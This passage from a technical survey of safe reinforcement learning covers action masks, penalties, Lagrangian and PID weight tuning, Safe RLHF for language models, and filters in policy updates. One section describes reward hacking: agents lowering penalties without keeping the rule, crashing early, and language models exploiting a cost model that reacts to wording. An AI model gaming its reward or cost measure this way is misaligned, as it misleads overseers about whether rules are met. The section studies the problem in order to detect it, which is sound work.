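| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 40 | 11.5% | 1 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.35% | 40 | 18.4% | 0.5 |

The largest map had 36 times as many cells as the smallest, but masked agents took only about twice as long to train on it. Penalties worked only on the smallest map, where the agent solved the task with a penalty of 0.01 but ended with a return of 0 when the penalty was 1.

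The penalised agents found a reward within the first 3.5 per cent of training on every map, so they did not fail for lack of ever finding one. The masked agents found one within the first 0.1 per cent. On the three larger maps, agents with a penalty of 0.01 or 0.1 had learned to avoid almost all invalid units by the end of training, but they still harvested next to nothing.

This was one simple task with a short training budget and fixed penalties, so it does not show that penalties always fail on large action sets. The mask also covered only the choice of unit and attack target, so agents could still give a unit an order that made no sense. Treating the eight choices separately reduces about three billion combinations on the largest map to 1,188 scores, but separate masks cannot express a rule that links two choices, such as "only a worker can harvest". To enforce such a rule, the agent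 has to make the choices in sequence, with a new mask after each one.

### Why useful actions disappear without a mask

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why unmasked training fails. For example, an agent might have to walk down a corridor to reach a staircase, the only place where the action "descend" works. Trying it anywhere else wastes a step, so updates in the corridor lower the action's score. The network uses the same weights for every state, and the staircase shares many features with the corridor, so the score falls on the staircase too. By the time the agent gets there, it hardly ever tries to descend.

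Their theorem assumes that each score is $u_a(s) = x(s) \cdot w_a$, where $x(s)$ is a fixed list of features and $w_a$ the weights for action $a$. In a deep network, $x(s)$ corresponds to the output of the second-to-last layer. All $n$ actions start with probability $1/n$. Let $s^*$ be a state that the agent has not yet visited, where $a$ is valid. The theorem has two conditions:

- In every visited state, $a$ is invalid and worth less than the best valid action by some positive margin.
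- The features of $s^*$ overlap with those of the visited states, in the sense that $x(s^*) \cdot \mathbb{E}[c(s)\,x(s)] > 0$.

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over visited states and $c(s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,|A(s, a)|$, where $A$ is the advantage, so a state counts for more if the agent often tries $a$ there and loses much by it. With learning rate $\eta$, one update lowers the score of $a$ at $s^*$ by

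$$\kappa = \eta\; x(s^*) \cdot \mathbb{E}[c(s)\,x(s)].$$

If $K_T$ is the sum of these reductions over $T$ updates, then

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}.$$

The proof relies on the changes to all the scores in a state adding up to zero. Because the exponential function is convex, the softmax denominator then cannot fall below its starting value, so it cannot offset the drop in the score of $a$. With 43 actions, lowering that score by a total of 5.5 reduces the probability of $a$ from 0.023 to below 0.0001.

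The bound is exponential in $K_T$, which is not the same as the number of updates. Each $\kappa$ contains $\pi(a \mid s)$, so the reductions shrink as the agent stops trying the action in the states it visits, and the probability may fall more slowly later.

Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its probabilities spread out. If the bonus has weight $\beta$ and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, an action's probability cannot fall below $e^{-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma))}$. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and common settings of $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this floor is $e^{-10{,}000}$, which is too small to help in practice. A much larger bonus would raise the floor but make the agent act more randomly in every state.

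Zabounidis and colleagues tested the prediction in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions and nine floors. The agent can descend only from a ladder, and only after killing eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the probability of choosing "descend" in states where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames and recovered only once the agent was reaching ladders often enough to relearn the action's value. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. Invalid actions in Craftax do nothing and don't reduce the reward, so the suppression does not depend on a penalty.

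The final returns differed much less. All the agents trained for a billion steps, with three kinds of network.

| Network | Craftax, mask | Craftax, no mask | Simpler Craftax, mask | Simpler Craftax, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.4 | 26.9 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| With memory | 38.3 | 36.7 | 20.4 | 19.8 |
| With memory and attention | 45.6 | 43.9 | 18.9 | 19.2 |

Suppression in these experiments mainly delayed learning, and a long enough training run could largely make up the delay. The agent has less time to recover in a short run, or in a task where it rarely reaches the states that matter. The theorem covers only the period before the agent first visits $s^*$ and does not predict how long recovery takes. It also treats the features as fixed, whereas a deep network changes them throughout training. As evidence for the second condition, the researchers measured correlations of 0.4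 to 0.8 between the features of states where an action was valid and the features of states where it was not.

A mask prevents the suppression but does not train the network to recognize which states allow which actions. The researchers therefore also trained it to predict the mask. With the true mask still in place, this raised the return of the network with memory and attention from 45.6 to 48.8, but it did not help the other two networks in the full version of Craftax.

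### Rescaling continuous actions

A network for continuous actions usually produces the mean and spread of a normal distribution, so there is no list of scores to mask. Krasowski and colleagues instead shrink the full range of each action to the allowed range:

$$\tilde{a} = (a - a_{\min})\,\frac{b_{\max} - b_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}} + b_{\min},$$

where $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ are the limits of the full range and $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ those of the allowed range. Suppose a robot's motors allow sideways speeds from −3 to 3 m/s, but the walls of a passage limit it to between −1 and 1 m/s. An output of 3 becomes 1, and an output of 1.5 becomes 0.5. Different outputs always produce different actions, which avoids the action aliasing that projection causes. However, the meaning of an output now depends on the state, and the formula also changes actions that were already allowed: 0.9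 becomes 0.3.

The method treats the allowed set as a box, with separate limits for each part of the action, and requires this box to have the same centre as the full range. For example, a robot with only one wall nearby might safely move at up to 1 m/s towards it and 3 m/s away from it. Centring the range on zero limits both to 1 m/s, so the agent loses the safe speeds between 1 and 3 m/s away from the wall.

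A box also works poorly when the parts of an action interact. A drone with two rotors climbs according to the sum of their thrusts and tilts according to the difference, so the safe range for one rotor depends on the other. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) tried to compute a safe box for such a drone, but the problem often had no solution. They developed three masks for convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points.

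The ray mask pulls each action towards the centre $c$ of the allowed set:

$$\tilde{a} = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{allowed}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{full}}(a)}\,(a - c),$$

where the two $\lambda$ are the distances from $c$ to the edge of the allowed set and of the full set, in the direction of $a$. If these edges are 1 and 4 units away, an action 2 units from the centre moves to 0.5 units. The scaling does not depend on the network's weights, so PPO's gradient is the same as without the mask.

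The generator mask represents the allowed actions as a zonotope, a shape made by adding line segments to a centre point. The policy chooses how far to go along each segment, and the action is $c + G\beta$, where $c$ is the centre, the columns of $G$ are the segments, and $\beta$ holds the policy's choices. If the policy is normal with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the action is also normal, with mean $G\mu + c$ and covariance $G\Sigma G^{T}$, so the gradient of its distribution has an exact formula.

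The distributional mask is the closest match to the discrete one. It sets the probability density to zero outside the allowed set and rescales the rest:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\int_{\text{allowed}} \pi_\theta(b \mid s)\,db}.$$

Stolz and colleagues compared the masks with plain PPO and with random replacement on four simulated tasks, with ten training runs per setting. The table gives the average returns after training.

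| Method | Reaching a goal past an obstacle | 2D drone | 3D drone | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions allowed | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| No mask | −71 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 19 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −14 | −0.23 | −0.66 | Too slow to test |

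The masks clearly beat random replacement on two tasks and roughly matched it on the drones. The walking robot's rule limited its total power, and breaking the rule ended the episode, so the agent without a mask learned almost nothing. When the researchers removed that rule, plain PPO earned 2,178, slightly more than the ray mask, but 99.95 per cent of its actions exceeded the power limit.

The distributional mask had a flaw in its update. Its exact gradient is

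$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \nabla_\theta \log \int_{\text{allowed}} \pi_\theta(b \mid s)\,db,$$

and the researchers left out the second term because it was too hard to compute. Suppose the policy's mean is 2 m/s towards a wall and the mask allows at most 1. Every executed speed then lies on the same side of the mean, simply because of the mask. The second term corrects for this, and without it the update can point in the wrong direction.

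Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, restored the missing term. The term has an exact formula if the allowed set is a box and the policy draws each part of the action independently. For other convex sets, they approximate it with boxes inside or around the set, and show how a union of boxes could cover sets with gaps, such as "pass the obstacle on the left or the right". On the obstacle tasks in two dimensions, agents with the corrected gradient learned well, while those without it struggled. The results on a drone were mixed, and in one PPO setting the uncorrected gradient did slightly better than the approximations.

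### What an erroneous mask does

As with a filter, a mask guarantees that the agent takes no forbidden actions only if it blocks all of them, and the agent can never discover a good action that the mask blocks.

A mask is most likely to block good actions when it encodes advice instead of a firm rule. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) builds masks from human rules of thumb. One type allows only actions within a distance $M$ of the action given by the rule of thumb. If that action is to order 100 items and $M = 20$, the agent can order only between 80 and 120, so it can never try 150, even if 150 would be better.

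Such masks considerably improved policies for sequencing cars in a paint shop. In an electricity task with a limited number of switch-offs, agents without human guidance never learned to manage the load. But Stappert and colleagues also found that overly restrictive masks can lower performance. When two masks apply, the program can require an action to pass both, which may leave no action available. It can instead give one mask priority and use the other only where the first forbids nothing.

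In *CAMEL* (2025), a language model suggests an action, and a mask restricts the agent to a range around it. Because the suggestion may be poor, the agent trains without the mask part of the time so that it does not rely too heavily on the suggestion. This suits advice about performance but not safety rules, which have to apply at every step.

### What checking every action costs

A discrete mask usually checks every action, so the computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of actions, as Krasowski and colleagues note. The card game's 32 comparisons are quick, but if each check simulates 100 steps of a fallback controller, 43 actions require 4,300 simulated steps for every real step. Checking only a few actions saves time, but the agent cannot learn properly if the mask leaves it too few to choose from.

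For continuous actions, most of the added training time often comes from computing the allowed set. In Stolz and colleagues' obstacle task, this required solving an optimisation problem at every step, and training took about 42 minutes with the generator mask but under 3 minutes with plain PPO. The walking robot's allowed set never changed, so the program could compute it in advance. With the generator mask, training then took 1.6 times as long as with plain PPO, and with the ray mask it took 2.7 times as long. The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long, because it needs a long random walk to draw each action.

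Sometimes it is impractical to build a complete mask in advance. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, give the example of designing a building, where each action refines the design and checking it may take extensive simulation. Their agent learns the mask by trying actions. Each attempt reveals an exact number whose sign shows whether the action was valid, and this number is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. An agent that avoids actions it can already predict are invalid makes at most $d$ invalid attempts, however many actions there are, because each invalid attempt reveals something new about the weights.

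The method's bound depends on exact feedback and on the weighted-sum assumption. Because the method doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids forbidden actions during training, it suits problems where an invalid attempt wastes a simulation run, but not those where it damages a machine.

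## Putting the constraint into the reward

A constraint in the reward lowers the reward for an action that breaks the rule, but only after the environment has processed that action. This works with any algorithm and requires only a way to recognise violations, not predict them. The agent can still try every action, so the rule is only a soft constraint under Krasowski and colleagues' grading.

### What each kind of penalty charges for

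A violation penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward when a state or action breaks the written rule. The penalty is zero throughout the permitted region, even in states from which a violation is unavoidable. The car 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s receives no penalty until it crashes. The critic has to learn from many such crashes that the mistake came earlier.

An override penalty requires a filter and subtracts reward each time the filter changes an action. It can be constant or grow with the size of the correction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* gives a common version, which is zero if the filter accepts the action $a$ and otherwise

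$$w\,\|a - \tilde{a}\|^2,$$

where $\tilde{a}$ is the corrected action and $w$ a weight.

A barrier-inspired term uses the function $h$, which measures how far the agent is from the edge. Yang and colleagues add the following term to the reward while a filter is also active:

$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min(\nabla h \cdot v + \alpha h,\ 0) + e^{-\|v - \tilde{v}\|^2/\sigma^2} - 1.$$

The first part measures how badly the proposed velocity $v$ breaks the barrier condition. The rest is a penalty that grows with the filter's correction but never exceeds 1. Both are zero when the filter accepts the proposal. A simpler term, such as $-0.1/h$, depends only on position, and its penalty grows as the agent nears the edge.

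Suppose a robot is 0.5 m from a wall and $\alpha = 2$, so the filter limits its approach to 1 m/s. With steps of 0.1 s, the robot would not reach the wall in one step at any of the speeds below.

| Penalty | 0.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3 m/s | Where it is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation, 10 per collision | 0 | 0 | 0 | The whole permitted region |
| Constant override, 1 each | 0 | 1 | 1 | Where the filter accepts the action |
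| Proportional override, $w = 1$ | 0 | 0.25 | 4 | Where the filter accepts the action |
| Yang and colleagues' term, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0 | 1.13 | 3.00 | Where the filter accepts the action |
| Distance term, $0.1/h$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Nowhere |

The violation penalty is the only one that never penalizes the agent inside the permitted region. With a least restrictive filter, an override penalty applies only to actions that would take the agent out of the recoverable region. With a barrier filter, it also applies when the robot approaches the wall at 1.5 m/s, although this breaks no rule and the robot could still stop. The distance term pushes the agent away from the wall even if the best route runs beside it.

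The proportional penalty also helps with action aliasing. The filter reduces both 1.5 and 3 m/s to 1 m/s, so without a penalty the critic learns the same value for both and gives the policy no direction back towards allowed speeds. A constant penalty doesn't fix this because it lowers both values equally. A proportional penalty lowers the value of 3 m/s more, so the policy can improve gradually.

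*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* tested this penalty with weights from 0.1 to 2. For an on-policy learner, the best weight clearly improved performance on balancing a pendulum and a drone, and slightly improved it on managing a building's energy. It slightly reduced performance on a navigation task whose shortest path runs close to obstacles. On the pendulum, larger weights could reduce performance considerably.

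### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a shortcut earns 5 extra reward and breaks the rule one time in ten. If each violation carries a penalty $P$, taking the shortcut changes the return by $5 - 0.1P$ on average, so it is worth taking whenever $P$ is below 50. At $P = 40$, the shortcut gains 1 per trip on average, so an agent that has learned correctly always takes it and breaks the rule on 10 per cent of trips.

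In general, if the gain is $g$ and the probability of a violation is $p$, the penalty must exceed $g/p$. For a shortcut that gains 5 and breaks the rule one time in a thousand, the penalty must exceed 5,000. Delay also raises the threshold. If the violation comes 50 steps after the choice and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent discounts the penalty to 61 per cent of its size, so a threshold of 50 rises to 83.

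The probability also changes as the agent improves. At $P = 100$, the original shortcut loses 5 on average, so the agent avoids it. If better steering reduces the risk to one in fifty, the shortcut gains 3 on average. The agent then starts to take it and break the rule again, because a fixed penalty doesn't limit how often violations happen.

An excessive penalty discourages the agent from getting the practice it needs. Suppose $P = 1{,}000$ and a careful driver could take the shortcut with a one-in-a-thousand risk of breaking the rule, for an average gain of 4. The untrained agent still breaks the rule one time in ten and loses an average of 95 per attempt, so it gives up the shortcut before it learns to drive carefully. If every movement is risky at first, the agent may learn to stand still. Large penalties also make returns noisy. The standard deviation per trip is 15 with a penalty of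 50 but 300 with a penalty of 1,000, which makes a gain of 4 hard to detect.

The two errors produce different training curves. If the penalty is too small, the task reward rises while violations level off well above zero. If it is too large, violations fall almost to zero early on, but the task reward stays flat. The combined reward rises in both cases, so it doesn't reveal either error. In the shortcut example, the combined reward ends at +1 with a penalty of 40 and rises from −95 to 0 with a penalty of 1,000.

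One way to choose a fixed weight is to try several. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight weights between 0.3 and 1,000 and chose the one with the lowest violation rate among those that did not clearly reduce the return. On a task with a simulated car, no weight met the return requirement, so the paper used 0.3, which came closest.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

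A penalty above 50 is meant to change which policy is best. Reward shaping is often meant to help the agent find the existing best policy sooner, but careless shaping can change which policy is best by accident. Suppose a robot loses 1 when it leaves its lane and gains 2 when it returns. Each round trip earns a net reward of 1, so the robot learns to weave in and out.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid such errors. The builder assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

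$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends on the starting state, not on the agent's actions, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

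For the same reason, potential-based shaping cannot forbid anything. Suppose the potential is −20 in a forbidden corridor and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma = 1$. The agent loses 20 on entering and gets 20 back on leaving, so a shortcut through the corridor is worth as much as before. If the episode ends inside the corridor, the final step must also return the 20. Otherwise, the shaping becomes an ordinary penalty. Ng and colleagues also proved that any reward change other than potential-based shaping or rescaling can alter the best policy in some environments.

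Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why shaping can still speed up learning. An agent with shaping makes the same updates as one that uses the potentials as its initial estimates of $Q(s, a)$. In the example, the agent starts as if it had already learned that the corridor is worth 20 less than other places. This can delay its first visits there, but experience gradually corrects the estimate. A potential that rises towards the goal likewise guides the agent before it has ever reached the goal.

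### A weight that adjusts during training

Builders often know how many violations they can accept but not which penalty will achieve this. Lagrangian methods let them set the limit and adjust the weight during training. Each violation adds to a cost, which the program records separately from the reward. The agent should maximise its expected return $J_R$ while keeping its expected cost $J_C$ at or below a limit $d$. The Lagrangian combines the two:

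$$L = J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - d).$$

The policy update increases $L$, with the weight $\lambda$ acting as the penalty per unit of cost. After each batch, the program also updates the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr).$$

With a limit of 25, a measured cost of 40 and a step size $\eta$ of 0.05, the weight rises by $0.05 \cdot 15 = 0.75$. At a cost of 15, it falls by 0.5, but not below zero. In the shortcut example, the weight would keep rising until the shortcut stopped being worthwhile, so nobody would have to calculate the 50.

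Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recommend separate critics for reward and cost. A single critic for the combined reward would have to relearn its estimates whenever the cost weight $\lambda$ changed. They also divide the objective by $1 + \lambda$ so that a large weight does not cause excessively large policy updates. At $\lambda = 9$, the objective becomes $0.1 J_R - 0.9 J_C$.

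### Why the weight oscillates

The weight reflects the sum of all past deviations from the limit, so it responds late. Suppose the weight starts at zero and four successive batches have costs of 40, 35, 30 and 25. The weight rises to 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5, then stays at 1.5. It is therefore highest when the cost reaches the limit, and it keeps pushing the cost down. If the cost then falls to 15 and stays there, the weight takes three more batches to return to zero. By then the agent may have become much too cautious, and once the weight is low the cost rises again.

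A smaller step size makes the response slower still, while a larger one makes the weight swing more violently. Stooke and colleagues reduce the oscillation with PID control, a standard engineering method whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative. It sets the weight to

$$\lambda = \max(0,\ K_P \Delta + K_I I + K_D D).$$

Here $\Delta = J_C - d$ is the current excess and $I$ is the running sum of excesses, which the program keeps at or above zero. $D$ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, the formula reduces to the ordinary method.

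With $K_I = 0.05$ and $K_P = 0.1$, the same four costs give weights of 2.25, 2.25, 2.0 and 1.5. The weight now responds strongly at once and starts to fall before the cost comes down to the limit. The derivative term raises the weight when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still under the limit. If the cost rises from 15 to 22, for example, a $K_D$ of 0.1 adds 0.7 to the weight.

In Stooke and colleagues' tests, simulated robots had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The proportional term reduced total violations during training on all four tasks when $K_I$ was below 0.1. Raising $K_I$ to 0.1 without the proportional term also removed the oscillation on a task with a four-legged robot, but the weight swung between extremes and the return fell.

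Later experiments found smaller benefits from PID control. Sootla and colleagues saw no significant difference between it and the ordinary update, even after considerable tuning. *LOCU* (2026) found that, with several constraints at once, PID control was fairly stable only in a narrow range of settings, such as $K_I = 0.001$.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds to PID control a temporary limit that starts at the agent's current cost and tightens smoothly to the real limit. It also estimates how much the cost is drifting for reasons other than the weight, and the update offsets that drift. The table shows violation rates during training for PPO and TRPO, an older on-policy algorithm.

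| Algorithm and task | Ordinary update | PID | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pushing a box | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, driving to a goal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, pushing a box | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, driving to a goal | 64% | 49% | 34% |

For PPO, the differences between the ordinary update and PID control are smaller than the variation between training runs. The new method's advantage is larger, but it almost disappeared with the off-policy algorithm TD3 on the driving task, where the violation rate fell only from 75 to 71 per cent. Most of the method's benefit may come from the gradual limit, since removing that limit in a separate PPO test on the same task raised the violation rate from 33 to 65 per cent. The gradual limit allows violations early in training by design, so it does not suit a robot that can damage itself.

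Solving for the weight $\lambda$ exactly still produces the swings, because the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$. The exact solution is zero when the cost is below the limit and the highest permitted weight when it is above. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by using a short search to find an intermediate weight. Its agents met their average cost limits in all six test settings.

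### What a limit on average cost allows

Even a perfectly adjusted weight controls only the average cost. Suppose the limit is 25. If nine episodes have a cost of 10 each and the tenth has a cost of 160, the average is 25, so the weight stays the same. When Sootla and colleagues trained a simulated car with a Lagrangian method, the average cost was 16.7, but a tenth of the episodes had a cost of 51 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of at least 64.

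A separate weight for each state can target the dangerous ones. The usual approach is to train a network that outputs $\lambda(s)$, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this makes the oscillation worse. Because the network generalises, a high weight at a hazard also raises the weight in safe states nearby. The paper's method stabilises training by adding a quadratic penalty.

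### Safe RLHF and its successors

Lagrangian methods also work for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the prompt is the state and the model's response is the action. A reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, supplies the reward. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a cost model that gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so a detailed answer to a dangerous question could rank high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness.

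Dai and colleagues first required every response to have a cost of at most zero. This was hard to ensure in training, so they limited the average cost instead and adjusted $\lambda$ as above. They compared this method with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but the adaptive weight did better still.

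After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. People also rated the final model more helpful than the original. The adaptive weight was not the only cause, because each round used new human judgements, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers wrote to provoke harmful responses.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a safety test after training that allows for sampling error. For example, if the cost limit is zero, a model with a measured average cost of −0.05 and a margin of error of 0.1 would fail the test. In experiments on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method produced safe models with high probability.

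Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, return to a fixed weight but charge only for average cost above the limit:

$$J_R - \lambda \max(0,\ J_C - d).$$

The penalty is zero while the average is within the limit, so the model earns no extra reward for being more cautious than necessary. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. A policy that exceeds the limit can earn at most $R_{\max}$ more than the best compliant policy, so exceeding the limit is worthwhile only if the penalty is at most $R_{\max}$. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the excess is therefore at most $R_{\max}/\lambda$. If $R_{\max} = 10$ and the tolerated excess is 0.1, the weight must be at least 100.

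The guarantee covers the best policy for this objective, which training may not find, and it still holds only on average. Pandit and colleagues also used a moderate weight rather than calculating one from $R_{\max}$. Human evaluators preferred their model's responses in about 60 per cent of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Part of the improvement may come from their new cost model, which matched human safety judgements about 92 per cent of the time.

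Two methods from 2026 depart further from the original. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates a response. It also describes RAD, a method by Chittepu and colleagues that constrains the distribution of costs instead of only the average.

### Lowering the penalty without keeping the rule

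An agent trained on a penalty learns to reduce the penalty, which it can sometimes do without obeying the rule. This is called reward hacking. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a hand-written reward can omit details, which makes reward hacking possible. For example, if the program counts a collision only at first contact, a robot can incur one penalty and then scrape along the wall for the rest of the episode.

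Penalties can also make it worthwhile to end an episode early. Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 0.5 for each step in a restricted zone and 10 for a collision, which ends the episode. If it needs 60 more steps to leave the zone, continuing adds a penalty of 30, while crashing immediately adds only 10. The builder can prevent this by making the collision penalty larger than any total penalty the robot could avoid by crashing.

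Learned costs give the agent more to exploit. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a critic that should have estimated costs between 0 and 100. Training pushed the policy toward actions with low estimates, and because nothing stopped the estimates from becoming negative, they fell to about −800. These negative costs acted as huge bonuses, and the return collapsed. Preventing the estimates from falling below zero solved the problem.

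A language model can exploit a cost model that reacts to words instead of meaning, because training then rewards careful wording as well as harmlessness. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model scored a harmless reply about lockpicks at 0.80, which counts as unsafe, and that harmful replies without suspicious words could pass.

An adaptive weight does not correct this, because it responds to the measured cost and falls when the agent finds a way to lower the measurement. The builder therefore needs a second count of violations that the reward does not use, such as human labels or a separate check of the written rule. If the penalty falls during training but this count does not, the agent is probably exploiting the penalty.

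## Changing how the policy is updated

When a filter overrides the agent, the policy update can use either the action the agent proposed or the one the environment received. A builder can also omit the filter and put the constraint into the update itself, so that each change to the policy must satisfy a limit on cost.

### Which action to store after an override

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds of training record. Suppose a robot near a wall is limited to 1 m/s when moving toward it. The agent proposes 3 m/s, the filter sends 1 m/s instead, and the environment returns a reward of 0.5. In records that include an override penalty, the penalty is 0.2.

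| Record | Krasowski and colleagues' name | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Naive | 3 m/s | 0.5 |
| Proposed action with penalty | Adaption penalty | 3 m/s | 0.3 |
| Executed action | Safe action | 1 m/s | 0.5 |
| Both | Both | 3 m/s and 1 m/s, as two transitions | 0.3 and 0.5 |

The stored next state is always the one that followed 1 m/s. If the filter accepts the proposal, all four records are the same.

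Updating with the proposed action suits on-policy algorithms, because they assume that the current policy produced the data. Suppose the policy draws speeds from a normal distribution with a mean of 2 m/s and a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The filter caps these proposals at 1 m/s, so the executed speeds average 0.92 m/s. A policy-gradient update shifts the mean in proportion to each action's advantage times its distance from the mean. The proposals' distances average zero, so an error that affects every advantage equally cancels out on average, but it remains with the executed speeds, whose distances average −1.08 m/s. If the critic overestimates the state's value, every advantage is too low, and updating with the executed speeds pushes the mean towards even higher speeds.

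Off-policy algorithms don't need actions from the current policy, so they can train on the executed action. But the critic then has no data on forbidden speeds, so its estimate for 3 m/s is a guess. The program therefore has to pass the policy's proposals through the filter before the critic evaluates them, including the next action in the critic's training target.

An action mask simplifies the choice of which action to store. With discrete actions, the proposed and executed actions are always the same. With rescaled continuous actions, the program should store the network's original output. Krasowski and colleagues warn that storing the rescaled version makes learning inconsistent.

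Of the 13 general-purpose replacement and projection methods that Krasowski and colleagues list in their survey, five store the proposed action, six add a penalty and two store the executed action. They recommend storing the proposed action with a penalty where possible, and this combination also did best in their benchmark. They recommend storing the executed action only for off-policy algorithms. They left open whether the policy gradient itself needs correcting for the filter or the penalty is enough.

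### What an overruled agent learns

Spieker objects to filters outside the agent. The agent does not learn that the filter overruled it, so it does not learn to avoid the action, and the reward does not match the action it selected. He proposes putting the constraint inside the agent, for example as a mask.

The mismatch disappears if the filter counts as part of the environment. As long as the filter stays the same, proposing 3 m/s always results in driving at 1 m/s, so 0.5 is the correct reward for that proposal. The agent also learns about overrides that hurt the task. If the filter replaces 3 m/s with a full stop, and stopping wastes time, the value of proposing 3 m/s falls.

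Spieker's objection does hold when the override carries no penalty. If 1 and 3 m/s lead to the same result, the agent has no reason to prefer 1 m/s. This lack of preference does not lower the best achievable return while a least restrictive filter stays in place, as Oh and colleagues' theorem shows, but it can make that return harder to reach.

### The filter as environment or as policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* examines this problem for filters that replace the agent's proposed action with the nearest allowed one. It compares two designs. In the first, the filter is part of the environment, and the agent learns a policy for proposed actions. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy, and the agent learns a policy for executed actions.

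The difference is clearest for a deterministic policy, which outputs a single action $a = \pi_\theta(s)$. Such algorithms train a critic $Q$ that estimates the value of each action, then adjust the weights $\theta$ so that the action moves in the direction in which $Q$ rises. With the filter in the environment, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q_{\text{env}}(s, a)\right].$$

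$\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ measures how the weights affect the proposal, and $\nabla_a Q_{\text{env}}$ measures how the proposal affects the return. The critic has to learn the filter's effect from data.

With the filter in the policy, the critic evaluates the executed action $\tilde{a} = F(s, a)$, and the chain rule adds a factor:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a F(s, a)\; \nabla_{\tilde{a}} Q_{\text{pol}}(s, \tilde{a})\right].$$

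The new factor $\nabla_a F$ is the filter's Jacobian, which measures how the executed action changes when the proposal changes slightly. Computing it requires differentiating the solution of the filter's optimisation problem.

The second design causes a problem for a policy that draws its actions at random, because projection moves many proposals onto the edge of the allowed set, where the executed actions have no ordinary probability density. The paper avoids this problem by using a result by Gros and colleagues, who showed that the gradient stays unbiased if the program combines the advantage of the executed action with the log-probability of the proposal. The program must therefore store both actions for each step.

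### Why the best values agree

In both designs, the policy proposes an action, the filter turns it into an allowed one, and the environment returns a reward and the next state. The designs differ only in whether the filter counts as part of the agent or part of the environment, so the same weights produce the same behaviour and return in both.

The two designs therefore have the same best return. Attaching the filter makes any proposal policy safe, and any safe policy can serve as a proposal policy because the filter leaves allowed actions unchanged. The proof assumes that the allowed set is convex, so that every proposal has exactly one nearest allowed action.

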